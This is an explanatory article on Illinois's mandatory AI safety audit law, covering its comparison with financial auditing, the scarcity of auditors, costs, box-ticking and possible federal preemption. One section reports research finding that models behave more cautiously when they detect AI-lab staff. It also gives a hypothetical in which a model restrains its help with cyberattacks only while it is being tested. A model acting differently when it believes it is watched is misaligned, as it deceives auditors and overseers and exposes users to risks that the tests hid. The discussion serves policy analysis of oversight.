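Supporters of mandatory audits argue that companies shouldn't be the only source of evidence about their own safety. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as adding independent verification to earlier laws that relied on developers' own documents. An annual audit would also cover companies that would never invite METR to review them, and companies couldn't withdraw from the audits without disclosing it after a bad result.

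The Transparency Coalition, which advised Illinois legislators on the bill's wording, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check large companies' books. Those firms risk their reputations whenever they sign off on accounts, and Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving those of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But Andersen's collapse came too late to help Enron's shareholders, which shows the limits of relying on reputation. Accounting fraud tends to come out when a company runs out of money, whereas a weak AI safeguard might go unnoticed for years if nobody attacks it.

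### Can auditors keep up?

Auditors don't yet have reliable methods for answering some of the most important questions. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment by the nonprofit lab Transluce, in which researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

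This could undermine a test that a company carries out exactly as promised. Suppose its staff send a new model 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and the company has promised to hold the model back if it helps with more than 10. The model recognises the staff and helps with 6, but it would help ordinary users with 30. The auditor confirms that the company ran the test and kept its promise, and the company releases a model that exceeds the limit threefold. (The effect here is much larger than Transluce's average.)

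Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both samples, which show what users already experience, and tests, which can probe dangers that haven't yet appeared. The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't require either kind of evidence. Such standards mostly concern how to collect and report evidence, not how many attacks a monitor should catch.

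Qualified auditors are also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, since otherwise nobody can check the work done in the missing roles. A full audit of a frontier company would then need an enormous team. A compliance audit needs fewer specialists, but someone still has to understand the training process well enough to notice what a document leaves out. The people best able to do this can usually work for the developers instead. They will also be in demand for work under the White House accord and the EU's code of practice when Illinois's first audits take place.

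Illinois and California both try to widen the supply of auditors. An accounting firm could qualify in Illinois by hiring outside experts in AI safety. In California, licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards don't have to meet some of AB 1405's separate rules on independence and reporting. Bringing in accountants should help with questions such as whether a log is complete, but less with judging whether a model is hiding an ability. One danger is that firms will concentrate on the checks they already know how to do.

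### Cost and box-ticking

Developers in Illinois pay for their own audits. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit at the second of their four assurance levels to cost $1 million or more. If the price stays near $1 million, that is at most a few tenths of a percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The cost is much harder to justify if the audit only confirms that the company has the right documents.

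The penalty gives companies little financial reason to buy a thorough audit. A company that refused any audit would risk at most $1 million for the first violation, about the price of a second-level audit. Later violations could cost up to $3 million.

The public cost is less certain. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the auditor register. If fees had to cover $5 million and 200 auditors registered, each would pay $25,000 a year. With 20 auditors, the fee would be $250,000, which could drive out small nonprofits and make the shortage worse. The state could avoid this by paying part of the cost.

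Box-ticking is a larger danger than the expense. A company and its auditor could complete the same checklist of documents every year and learn almost nothing about the safeguards. The Illinois act makes this harder to hide because the company has to publish the auditor's methods. But the act doesn't set a minimum assurance level, so a shallow audit might satisfy the law as long as the report described it honestly. Illinois could address this weakness by requiring auditors to test a few important safeguards each year and report the results to the state, even if the public saw only a summary.

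### A possible federal override

Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Pritzker has argued Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". The day after Newsom signed California's bills, MLex (2026) reported that he and major AI companies also want national standards. Companies have a reasonable complaint about state-by-state requirements, because if several states required separate audits, scarce experts would spend much of their time checking the same safeguards for different reports.

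Under the Illinois act, the state can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own requirements, but only if the federal law or document also requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

Congress could still override the state law. The three main federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place, but a later bill might not. If Congress passed a weaker national law before January 2028 that overrode state audit requirements, the Illinois audits would be cancelled before the first one began.
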